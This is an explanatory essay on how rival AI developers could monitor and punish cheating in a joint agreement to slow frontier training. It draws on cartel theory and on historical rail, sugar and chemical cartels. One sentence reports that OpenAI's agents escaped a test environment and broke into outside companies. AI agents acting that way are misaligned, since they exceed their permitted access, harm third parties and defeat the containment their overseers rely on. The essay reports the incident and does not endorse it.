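# Monitoring and penalties in a safety cartel among AI firms

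## Why rival AI firms would restrain themselves together, and why they might cheat

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to compete less, most often by charging more or producing less. Together the members earn more than they would as rivals, but each could earn even more by secretly breaking the agreement while the others keep to it. Economists who study cartels therefore focus much of their work on how members detect and punish cheating. This problem became relevant to AI developers in 2026, after some of their leaders began to say publicly that the industry should slow down together.

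A safety cartel here means an agreement among competing AI developers to restrain development or release for the sake of safety. The term does not imply that such an agreement exists, or that one would be good or bad. A member deviates, or cheats, when it breaks the agreed restraint.

Firms can hold back together through an explicit agreement, in which they exchange promises in a contract, at a meeting or over the phone. They can also coordinate tacitly, without promises, when each firm holds back because it expects its rivals to respond in kind. The owners of two petrol stations at the same crossroads may both keep their prices high because each knows the other would match a cut within the hour. Competition law is much harder on explicit agreements, but tacit coordination works only where firms can see what their rivals are doing.

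### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to restrain themselves or race. The numbers here are invented. If both make the same choice, each earns a profit of 8. If only one races, it earns 13 and the other earns 3. Each firm then subtracts its expected loss from a serious AI accident, which is 1 if neither races, 3 if one does and 5 if both do.

| | B restrains | B races |
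|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 7, B gets 7 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
| **A races** | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B restrains, A gets 7 by restraining and 10 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 3 by racing. A therefore gets 3 more by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. So both race and get 3 each, although each would have got 7 if both had restrained. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each confess although both would do better if both stayed silent. Journalists were applying the name to the AI industry by late July 2026, in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

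Whether developers face this dilemma depends on how they judge their own risk. By racing, A gains 5 in profit and adds only 2 to its own expected loss. A developer that estimated the added loss at more than 5 would hold back without an agreement. But most of the damage from a serious accident would probably fall on people outside the company, and a firm that counts only its own losses ignores that damage.

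A price cartel has no second term of this kind. Its members gain because their customers pay more. In the table, profits are 8 each whether both firms restrain or both race, so the whole improvement from 3 to 7 comes from lower shared risk. Felstead (2025) argues for cooperation on this ground in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, saying that commercial pressure may drive developers into a race to the bottom on safety and that voluntary coordination could reduce shared catastrophic risks.

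Real restraint would probably also weaken competition. Firms would save money by doing fewer training runs, and slower releases would give each product longer on the market before a rival overtook it. If profits under joint restraint rose from 8 to 10, each member would get 9 instead of 7, and the gain from cheating would shrink from 3 to 1. This would make the agreement easier to keep but also harder to defend, and an outsider could not tell from a firm's willingness to join whether it was attracted by the added safety or the higher profits.

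The agreement could leave outsiders better or worse off overall. The public gains if the risk of an accident falls. Customers lose if better models arrive later or cost more, and so do patients whose treatment depends on research that AI would have sped up. Developers outside the agreement gain business and perhaps the technical lead, which is also bad for safety if they are less careful than its members.

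### What the members would hold back

Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running AI models. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. In a training run, which can last weeks or months, a developer feeds data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. In 100 days, 100,000 chips that each carry out 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A compute cap is an agreed limit on the compute used in one training run or over a given period.

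A pause stops specified training or development until stated conditions are met. Pacing only slows the rate at which capabilities improve. A release makes a model available to people outside the company, while internal deployment means the company uses a model without releasing it. An agreement to delay releases would not restrict internal deployment, which is a large gap because developers now use their newest models to help build the next ones.

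### How the idea became live in 2026

Leading developers took up the idea of an agreed slowdown after Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for the Anthropic Institute, on 4 June 2026. By May, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged. Favaro and Clark were concerned with this trend leading to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing work on the most capable models.

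Favaro and Clark set demanding requirements for a meaningful pause. Several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Favaro and Clark treated detectability as a lower standard than verification, but thought even detectability would be much harder to achieve for AI than for other technologies. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and their inputs have many other uses. A developer that carries on while the others pause could also take the lead.

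Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if verification systems existed and other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This offer required little of the company in June, because no such systems existed.

Staff at AI firms took the next step with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of 28 July that asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A day later the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put their number at 1,224 and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement. He quoted a tally, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's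 had signed, while Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party to support it, rather than to pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

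Frontier AI development seemed to pause for a few weeks in the summer of 2026. On 19 August, Siegler (2026) remarked in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the developers were "sort of paused", although they had no formal agreement. There were simpler explanations than tacit coordination. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Axios, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Nolan reported that the US government had also been restricting which frontier models companies could offer. Outsiders may therefore struggle to tell whether firms that pause at the same time are waiting for one another or have separate reasons.

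Outside pressure on the developers also grew. The lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called on them to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing, in a letter dated 4 September (New York State Assembly, 2026).

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself only to this step. Second, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though legal obstacles meant that some forms of coordination would need government support. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as that proved possible. Amodei did not propose halting training. He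 thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on safety work.

The endorsements arrived within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and added that the details needed working through. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip seller Nvidia, dissented, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

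### What the firms agreed and what they only endorsed

None of this bound any company to a pace, and rivals can work together on safety for a long time without agreeing on one. The firmest promises concerned evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported Altman saying that OpenAI would take them in too, and that the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported OpenAI's head of global affairs saying that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) covered a report of private talks about a new safety body.

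The White House accord of 29 September does not fill the gap either. Six companies signed it, and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes their commitments as voluntary. The companies have since accepted five deadlines, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) listed on 6 December. The deadlines cover safety teams, auditors, a plan for technical controls, standards for those controls and board reviews, but none limits training or release. As of 6 December, no agreement between rival developers on the pace of development was publicly known.

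So far, only one company has shown restraint, and it acted on its own. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with the conditional offer his company made in June. He proposed legal speed limits instead and announced some first steps. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. It has also delayed the main training of its next model from November until January at the earliest. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments and wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

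One firm's waiting period could begin tacit coordination if rivals responded with waits of their own, but it is not a cartel by itself. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) found the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He made what he considered an optimistic assumption, that six more generations of models lie between the start of full self-improvement and a critical level of capability. The waits would then add a total of 84 days.

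### The dispute over motives

Many people doubt that the companies are motivated by safety. Critics usually accuse them of regulatory capture, where firms shape the rules that govern them to keep competitors out. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process too costly for generic drug makers, and gives restrictions on open-source models as its first example. Others point to the timing of the June essay. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation near $1 trillion just days before the essay.

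In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) offers a more careful version. He thinks Amodei's concern is probably genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf argues that all the proposals in the September essay happen to benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. His main objection would apply even if everyone involved were sincere. He expects the industry to capture any monitor that doesn't have government force behind it.

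Robert O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, answers in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows among the signatories means it. He suspects that talk of hidden motives is partly a way to avoid facing how serious things are. But he is vouching only for people he knows, most of whom do not set company policy. OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026, which Altman attributed to the amount of safety work left, is better evidence of sincerity because it was costly, though a company may have several reasons for delaying a share sale.

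In a post that Berkowitz quotes, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would expose their campaign as a bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop". A refusal would be weaker evidence than Sacks suggests, because a sincere company might also refuse to slow down alone when the table gives it 0 and its rival 10 for doing so. Sincerity would not make an agreement safe either, because a member that believes in the restraint would still have to worry about a rival carrying on in secret.

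Whatever its members' motives, a safety cartel would last only if they could detect cheating reliably and early enough to act on it, and could credibly threaten to punish it. The penalty would have to outweigh the gain from cheating, and the other members would have to be willing to impose it even when doing so hurt them too.

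## How detection and punishment sustain an agreement in theory

Two firms that faced the prisoner's dilemma only once would both race, because neither could later punish the other for cheating. Firms that compete for years can punish each other, and since the 1960s economists have worked out how quickly and reliably they must detect a breach for the threat of punishment to deter cheating. This work focused on prices and output, but the reasoning applies to any restraint that a member could profitably break in secret, including a limit on training.

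### Cheating as a problem of information

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed that the few large sellers in a market want to collude, and argued that they often fail because the agreement is hard to police. A seller can profit by secretly cutting its price, so every agreement needs enforcement. Stigler thought enforcement consisted mostly of detecting these cuts, because once the other sellers know about a cut they can match it, and it stops winning business.

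Small risks of discovery add up to a large one. If a rival has probability p of hearing about any one secret discount, its chance of hearing about at least one of n discounts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p is 1%, that chance is 63% for discounts to 100 customers and 99.996% for 1,000. Stigler concluded that sellers would often keep to the agreed price with small buyers while secretly cutting it for a few big ones. Likewise, if 100 employees knew about a forbidden training run and each independently had a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance of a leak would be 63%.

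Some colluding groups have inspected one another's accounts, but Stigler thought even this gave only limited assurance. Without direct evidence, firms have to infer cheating from its results. A secret discount is useless to the cheater unless it attracts customers, so a firm that keeps losing buyers to one rival has reason to suspect cheating. Lost customers are a much weaker clue in AI, because a developer that secretly trained a better model could use it internally to speed up its research long before any customer switched.

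Customers also switch sellers for innocent reasons, so firms have to tell cheating from bad luck. Carlton and Peltzman's *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game in which a player who should lose about 15 rounds in 50 loses 20. Luck alone would produce a result that bad about 8% of the time. The chance falls to about 2% for 40 losses in 100 rounds, and to practically zero for 400 in 1,000. A developer does only a few of its largest training runs in a year, so statistical evidence against it would build up slowly.

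Firms can detect cheating sooner by pooling what they know. In one of Stigler's examples, ten firms share 100 customers, and each customer has a 90% chance of staying with its usual supplier. If every firm watches only its own losses, a cheater can raise its sales by about 50% before the others have grounds to suspect it. If the other nine combine their information, it can raise them by only about 29%. But one of the nine may be cheating too, which makes the pooled information less reliable.

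The terms of the agreement also affect how well members can police it. Stigler's ideal was a fixed market share for each firm, with inspection of output and compensation for any firm that fell short. In a price cartel, however, the output records also reveal the scheme to the authorities. He put "directions of research" at the other extreme, where firms would struggle even to identify a joint policy. Members who can detect cheating only slowly or partially have to settle for a weaker agreement, such as a price just above the competitive one, so that cheating gains them little.

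### How long a breach can stay hidden

Matching a price cut costs the other firms money too, so a theory of cartels has to explain why they would do it. In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, Friedman (1971) treated an industry as a "supergame", an endless series of ordinary games between the same players. He argued that the usual idea of a threat makes no sense in this setting, and analysed the temptation to cheat instead.

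Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, summarise an earlier proposal in which firms keep to the agreed output until a fall in the market price suggests cheating. From then on they all produce at the Cournot level, where each firm's output is its best response to the output of the others. The punishment is credible because this is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no firm can gain by changing its output alone.

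How fast the others must react depends on three levels of profit per quarter. A firm earns π<sub>C</sub> when everyone complies, π<sub>D</sub> while it cheats undetected and π<sub>P</sub> under punishment, each net of the accident losses it expects to bear itself. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm gives to next quarter's profit relative to this quarter's. The detection lag L is the number of quarters for which the cheater collects π<sub>D</sub> before the others can act. *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2005) gives essentially the same derivation but counts the lag from zero.

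A firm that always complies earns a stream of profits worth this much today:

π<sub>C</sub> + δπ<sub>C</sub> + δ<sup>2</sup>π<sub>C</sub> + … = π<sub>C</sub> / (1 − δ)

A firm that cheats earns π<sub>D</sub> for L quarters and π<sub>P</sub> ever after, which is worth:

[(1 − δ<sup>L</sup>)π<sub>D</sub> + δ<sup>L</sup>π<sub>P</sub>] / (1 − δ)

Complying pays at least as well if π<sub>C</sub> ≥ (1 − δ<sup>L</sup>)π<sub>D</sub> + δ<sup>L</sup>π<sub>P</sub>. Rearranging gives the condition for the agreement to last:

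**δ<sup>L</sup> ≥ (π<sub>D</sub> − π<sub>C</sub>) / (π<sub>D</sub> − π<sub>P</sub>)**

Suppose a firm earns 10 a quarter by complying, 16 by cheating and 4 under punishment. The right-hand side is then 6/12, or 0.5. With a quarterly δ of 0.9, profit a year away counts for about 66% of profit today. The agreement holds if the other firms take six quarters to react, because 0.9<sup>6</sup> is 0.53, but fails if they take seven, because 0.9<sup>7</sup> is 0.48. In present value, complying is worth 100. Cheating is worth 52 if the others react after one quarter, 81 after four, 96 after six and 103 after seven.

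The longest lag that the agreement can survive changes a good deal with the other numbers:

| Change to the example | Longest lag the agreement survives |
|---|---|
| None | 6 quarters |
| Firms are more patient (δ = 0.95) | 13 quarters |
| Firms are less patient (δ = 0.8) | 3 quarters |
| Cheating pays 22 instead of 16 | 3 quarters |
| Punishment leaves the cheater 0 instead of 4 | 9 quarters |
| Punishment leaves the cheater 8 instead of 4 | 2 quarters |

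Even a punishment that wiped out the cheater's profits forever would let the agreement survive a lag only three quarters longer. Loosening the agreement can help as much. If the members allowed one another more training, so that complying paid 9 and cheating only 12, the agreement would also survive a lag of nine quarters. Overgaard and Møllgaard note more generally that firms can sometimes sustain partial collusion when they cannot sustain full collusion.

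All these figures assume that punishment never ends. If the members plan to forgive the cheater eventually, they must punish for longer when they are slow to detect cheating. In the base example, two quarters of punishment are enough if they react after one quarter, but they need eight if they react after a year and 21, more than five years, if they react after six quarters. Members may be unwilling to punish for that long. Punishment hurts them too, and they would all gain by agreeing to start again, so a cheater who expects them to do so has little to fear.

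### How likely detection has to be

Some breaches never come to light. Suppose that the others discover a breach at the end of the quarter with probability q, and otherwise never learn of it. A firm that cheats for one quarter gains π<sub>D</sub> − π<sub>C</sub>. If the others catch it, it loses π<sub>C</sub> − π<sub>P</sub> in every later quarter, and this loss is worth δ(π<sub>C</sub> − π<sub>P</sub>)/(1 − δ) today. Cheating does not pay if q times the loss is at least as large as the gain, which gives the second condition:

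**q ≥ (1 − δ)(π<sub>D</sub> − π<sub>C</sub>) / (δ(π<sub>C</sub> − π<sub>P</sub>))**

In the example the gain is 6 and the loss is 54, so members need only about an 11% chance of catching a cheater each quarter to deter cheating. At that rate, a firm that cheated every quarter would last nine quarters on average before being caught. A fixed lag stops deterring cheating sooner, at six or seven quarters. Random detection allows a longer average delay because the cheater might be caught early, and with discounting, early punishment reduces the cheater's payoff most. Unpredictable checks can therefore deter cheating with a longer average delay than a scheduled inspection.

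The 11% may even be too high for breaches that leave lasting evidence. An unnoticed price cut is soon over, but a secretly trained model and its records still exist a year later, so monitors have more chances to find them.

Meeting both conditions makes an agreement possible but does not produce one. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient firms can sustain any outcome from no collusion to perfect collusion. They still have to settle on one of these outcomes, which may require discussing their intentions. They then need information about past conduct to police the agreement. More information usually makes cooperation easier, although theorists have found cases where it makes cooperation harder.

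### Noise, false alarms and price wars

The example so far assumes that members never suspect an innocent firm. Real monitoring produces false alarms, which weaken the agreement in two ways. Complying becomes less valuable, since an honest firm may be punished anyway. Cheating also adds less to the risk of punishment, because an honest firm already faces some. If f is the false alarm rate per quarter, the required probability of detection in the example rises from 11% to 11% plus twice f. At a false alarm rate of 5%, members would have to catch cheating with a probability of 21% per quarter, and complying would be worth 81 instead of 100.

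Members can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but they will then miss more cheating. Suppose a monitor estimates each developer's computing every quarter. The estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, around an average of 100 for a developer that complies and 120 for one that cheats. The members punish any developer whose estimate exceeds a threshold:

| Threshold | False alarm rate per quarter | Chance of catching a cheat per quarter | Value of the agreement to a member |
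|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 16% | 84% | 65 |
| 120 | 2.3% | 50% | 90 |
| 130 | 0.1% | 16% | 99 |
| 140 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 40, because cheating pays and the agreement collapses |

The members do best with a threshold just over 130. It misses most individual breaches but still deters them, and it hardly ever punishes an innocent developer. The members could choose it safely only if they knew how large the errors in the monitor's estimates were. If cheating raised the estimate by slightly less than they thought, they would lose the deterrent without noticing.

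Green and Porter modeled firms that cannot observe one another and see only the market price, which falls when a firm produces too much but also when demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to Cournot output for a fixed period before resuming the agreement. A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but raises the risk of setting off this punishment. In equilibrium the added risk exactly offsets the gain, so no firm overproduces.

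Weak demand still sometimes sets off a price war, even though every member can work out that the others have complied. If members ignored a low price for that reason, they could overproduce without risk, and everyone would start doing it. Green and Porter describe a hypothetical industry in which the price has a 2.5% chance of hitting the trigger in any normal week and each price war lasts ten weeks. That works out at one price war a year, so members spend a fifth of their time in price wars although nobody has cheated. The figures are close to estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

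A price cartel can tolerate this, since it loses some profit for ten weeks and then resumes as before. A safety cartel would fare worse if its punishment was a return to unrestricted training. Its members would have more capable models after the ten weeks and would be unlikely to give them up, so a false alarm could permanently defeat part of the agreement's purpose.

Later work showed which punishments work best. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) found that some of the best equilibria in Green and Porter's model need only two levels of output, however complicated the history of prices. Firms play either the best equilibrium available or the worst. *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) named this the "bang-bang" property and extended it to many games in which the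 players differ. In a 1992 passage quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), Pearce explained that mild punishment has to follow a wider range of signals to deter cheating, and a wide range is worse at separating good behaviour from bad. For the same reason, the members in the table do better with a threshold of 130 than with 110.

Punishing every firm is wasteful if the evidence implicates only one. In Green and Porter's model, all firms sell the same product at the same price, so they cannot single out a suspect. *Efficient budget balancing cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (1991) instead gives each firm its own product and allows payments between members. The pattern of prices then reveals the likely cheater, which makes collective punishment unnecessary. AI developers are closer to this second case because they sell distinguishable products and a monitor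 could observe each company separately. A safety cartel could therefore penalize only the suspect while the others kept to their restraint.

### The Airtours criteria

Competition authorities use the same theory for the opposite purpose, to stop markets from becoming places where firms can easily coordinate. The standard test in EU merger law comes from *Airtours v Commission* (2002). The European Commission had blocked a merger between two British package holiday companies, Airtours and First Choice, because it expected the three large operators that remained, with about 80% of the market, to hold back capacity together. The EU's Court of First Instance annulled the decision. It held that tacit coordination of this kind requires three things:

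- **Transparency:** each firm can observe what the others are doing precisely and quickly enough to know whether they are keeping to the common policy.
- **Deterrence:** the prospect of retaliation gives each firm a lasting reason not to depart from that policy.
- **No disruption from outsiders:** the reactions of present and future competitors, and of customers, would not undo the results.

The Commission's case failed on transparency because the operators made their main capacity decisions about 18 months before the season. Airtours alone flew from 21 airports to around 50 destinations, or more than 1,000 possible routes, and it changed the mix considerably from year to year. For summer 1999 it raised its capacity to Fuerteventura by 19% while cutting departures there from Manchester by 13%. A rival with only partial information of this kind could not have told whether Airtours was breaking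 a common policy or adjusting to demand.

Retaliation would also have been too late and too weak. Operators could add at most 10% to their capacity once bookings had begun, and late additions tended to have inconvenient flights and poor rooms, so the cheater would have kept the advantage of moving first. Rivals could have stopped promoting Airtours holidays in their own travel agencies, but this would have affected only 16% of its sales and cost them their commission.

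The court wrote these criteria for tacit coordination, but the consultancy Oxera's *Package deal* argues that they also reflect the economics of explicit cartels. They remain relevant as EU merger policy changes. The Commission adopted new merger guidelines on 7 December 2026 for deals notified after 1 January 2027, according to Sky TG24's *Ue, adottate le linee guida su fusioni e acquisizioni* (2026). The law firm McDermott's *A new era for EU merger control* found that the draft guidelines put more emphasis on coordinated effects, the risk that a merger makes it easier for the remaining firms to coordinate rather than compete.

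The third criterion accounts for competition from outside the cartel, which the two formulas leave out. If outside developers took enough business to cut a member's profit from 10 to 8, and the other profits stayed the same, the longest lag the agreement could survive would fall from six quarters to three. Such competition could remove the members' reason to comply even if they monitored one another perfectly.

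### Where AI development strains the assumptions

The formulas depend on the firms meeting repeatedly with no end in sight. Rasmusen (2005) explains in *Reputation and Repeated Games* that if everyone knows which round is the last, everyone cheats in it because nobody can punish them afterwards. Cooperating in the round before then earns no reward, so everyone cheats in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. AI developers might face a similar problem if they expected one of them to reach a level of capability that settled the competition. Under Häggström's assumption of six more generations of models, they would have few rounds and could roughly foresee the last one.

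An unknown end date does less damage than a known one, because it works like a lower discount factor. If the rivalry has a 10% chance of ending for good each quarter, δ falls from 0.9 to 0.81. The agreement then survives a lag of three quarters instead of six, and members need a 23% chance of catching cheating each quarter instead of 11%.

Payoffs also have to stay much the same from one quarter to the next. Green and Porter list stability over time first among the features an industry needs for their model to apply, because firms must be able to form accurate expectations. AI fits this condition poorly. Steady growth in profits would help the agreement by making future cooperation worth more, but a sudden jump in what a firm could gain by cheating, perhaps because a breakthrough seems close, is more dangerous. The agreement in the example holds until cheating pays more than 64 per quarter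 if the others can react after one quarter, but only until it pays more than about 21 per quarter if they need a year.

A secret price cut raises profits only while it lasts, but a developer that trains in secret still has a better model after the run ends. Suppose one quarter of forbidden training raises the developer's profits to 16 for a whole year, and the other firms can catch it only in the first quarter. To deter the training, they would need a 30% chance of catching it in that quarter.

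The most important assumption is that punishment remains possible. Both formulas set the cheater's profit under punishment at 4, however long it has been cheating. If a secret lead meant the others could only reduce that profit to 8, they would have to react within two quarters to deter cheating. If the cheater could still earn 10 or more under the harshest punishment, as it might with a decisive lead, even immediate and certain detection would not deter it.

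## What real cartels show about monitoring

Some cartels left detailed records, usually because a government prosecuted them or they operated legally and in the open. Their members worked hard to find out what the others were doing, but they punished one another less often and more gently than the theory predicts.

### Price wars on the railways

An early test of Green and Porter's idea that price wars can break out without any cheating used the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that carried grain and other freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. The cartel was legal because the United States had no federal antitrust law until 1890. It set an official freight rate and allotted each railway a share of the traffic.

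Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether changes in demand and costs alone could explain price movements. He rejected that explanation in favour of one in which the railways switched between colluding and competing. But it is hard to say exactly when they switched. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, compared Porter's estimates with press reports from the time. Out of 328 weeks, the railways were colluding in 203 according to the press and 246 according to Porter's method. For the 104 weeks of 1884 and 1885, the press count was 34 and Porter's was 59.

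If cheating had set off the price wars, one railway's share of the traffic should have looked unusual shortly beforehand. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, tried four measures of unusual shares and found little sign that any of them mattered, whereas random shocks to demand did. Using data on grain prices, Mariuzzo and Walsh similarly found that the cartel became unstable after prices in New York departed from what traders had expected. The price wars therefore look like false alarms, as Green and Porter's model predicts, even though newspapers published the cartel's weekly statistics.

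The economist Paul MacAvoy, however, argued in 1965 that the railway cartels failed because they could not stop their members from cheating. Later work on the committee has largely neglected this view. Grain brokers at the time expected the breakdowns and stored grain in Chicago until the next one made shipping cheap.

### How the sugar refiners handled accusations

Fourteen firms with nearly all of America's cane sugar refining capacity founded the Sugar Institute in December 1927. It operated until 1936, when the Supreme Court ruled against most of its practices. In *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001), Genesove and Mullin studied more than 500 pages of notes that Louis Placé, an executive at a mid-sized refiner, wrote about the Institute's meetings. The notes cover nearly a hundred meetings from January 1929 to mid-1930, and they are candid because only about six of his colleagues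 read them.

The Institute never fixed prices or output directly. Refiners already matched one another's published price cuts, often within minutes, so only a secret discount could win customers. The Institute therefore standardised how its members did business, which made such discounts easier to detect. It banned quantity discounts and long-term contracts. It also made refiners report every sale of damaged sugar, because a firm could give a favoured customer a discount by invoicing good sugar as damaged. Refiners kept finding loopholes. When the Institute banned them from storing sugar in customers' warehouses, they turned to warehouses linked to brokers, and the Institute had to ban those too.

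To preserve this transparency, the Institute refused requests from large buyers in Buffalo for delivery by barge, which could conceal discounts, even though the buyers would have paid the much higher rail rate. Even so, the refiners' margin rose by 20 to 25 cents per 100 pounds of sugar, and more than doubled as a share of the price.

When one refiner accused another of cheating, the members argued the case at a meeting. In March 1929 the firm American accused Federal of giving a hidden discount by loading barges free of charge, and the dispute was over whether "free on board" included loading. In another case, investigators found an invoice that seemed to prove that the refiner Godchaux was supplying a forbidden broker. Placé examined it and concluded it was only a bookkeeping entry, and all the refiners were told of the mistake. If the cartel had punished every suspicious signal, either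 accusation could have started a price war.

Even proven cheating rarely led to a price war. A refiner caught in a single breach would confess, make excuses or blame its broker, then stop, and the matter usually ended there. If the breach was open or went on for some time, the other refiners matched it, for example by cutting their rail rates to the same level. Members threatened to drop the whole code only in parts of the South, where cheating was widespread. Genesove and Mullin point out that the refiners tolerated some cheating to avoid punishing the innocent, which is the reverse of the trade-off in Green and Porter's model.

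They were lenient partly because a breach was not always the company's decision. Brokers earned a commission on every sale, so they had more to gain from a secret discount than the refiners they worked for did. An AI developer could have the same problem if a research team, eager for results, was more willing than its managers to break an agreement.

The Institute also needed its members' consent to inspect them. Godchaux withdrew permission to audit its stocks until a rival, Colonial, stopped breaking the rules. In an earlier study, *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, Genesove and Mullin observe that a trade association has less power to audit its members than a head office has to audit its divisions.

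### Members who reported on themselves

*Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes several chemical cartels of the 1990s that relied on members to report their own sales. In one, the five main producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, set a sales quota in tonnes for each firm. Every month they sent their sales figures to Kanji Mimoto, an executive at the largest member, Ajinomoto, who prepared a "scorecard" for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A firm that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from firms that had sold less than theirs.

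The citric acid cartel set quotas as market shares. Its five members reported their figures each month to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, who passed them back by telephone, and independent Swiss auditors checked the figures. A firm that sold more than its quota one year had to buy from the others the next. In November 1991 the members decided that Haarmann & Reimer had to buy 7,000 tonnes from Archer Daniels Midland. Stigler expected firms to cut prices secretly for large buyers, and the cartel's customers included Coca-Cola and Procter & Gamble, yet each member's production stayed very close to plan. In the vitamins cartels, members met every quarter to compare market shares with quotas and adjust their sales.

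Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, a country paid $4 into a common fund for each ton it produced above its quota and received $2 from the fund for each ton it fell short.

Cartel members sometimes lied. In the lysine cartel, Ajinomoto, whose own executive kept the scorecard, hid 3,500 tonnes from the cartel's auditors, about 5% of its 1992 quota. Another member, Cheil, admitted giving the others misleading figures. But the lysine agreement largely worked, and investigators who checked the sales figures exchanged at a meeting of the carbonless paper cartel against actual sales found them accurate.

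A firm that reports lower sales pays less compensation, so this honesty needs explaining. Harrington and Skrzypacz built a model in which honest reporting can be rational. Each of n firms pays an amount z for every unit it reports selling, and the other firms share the money equally. A firm that sells a unit itself, instead of leaving the sale to a rival, pays z and also misses its share of the rival's payment, z/(n − 1), for a total cost of nz/(n − 1). With five firms and a z of 4, each extra sale costs a firm 5, which makes undercutting the others less attractive.

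Under-reporting by one unit would still save the firm 4, but it would also put the firm's future profits at risk, because in the model the cartel is more likely to collapse when the members' reported sales add up to a low total. The firm has no reason to exaggerate its sales either, because the total might then exceed what the market could have bought, which also endangers the cartel.

The scheme works only if firms are patient and demand is fairly steady. Otherwise an honest but low total would end the cartel too often. If μ is average total demand and M is the most the market could buy, the condition in the simplest case is:

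**μ / (M − μ) > n − 1**

In the model, average demand has to be above 80 with five firms and a maximum of 100, but only above 50 with two firms. The model shows that truthful reports can be in a firm's interest, but not why these firms told the truth. Harrington and Skrzypacz acknowledge that there is little evidence of members discussing what would make the cartel collapse.

A firm in a cartel can produce an invoice to prove that it made a sale, but it has no document to prove that it made no others. Similarly, an AI developer could open the records of a declared training run to inspection without proving that it had carried out no undeclared ones.

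### Monitors from outside the industry

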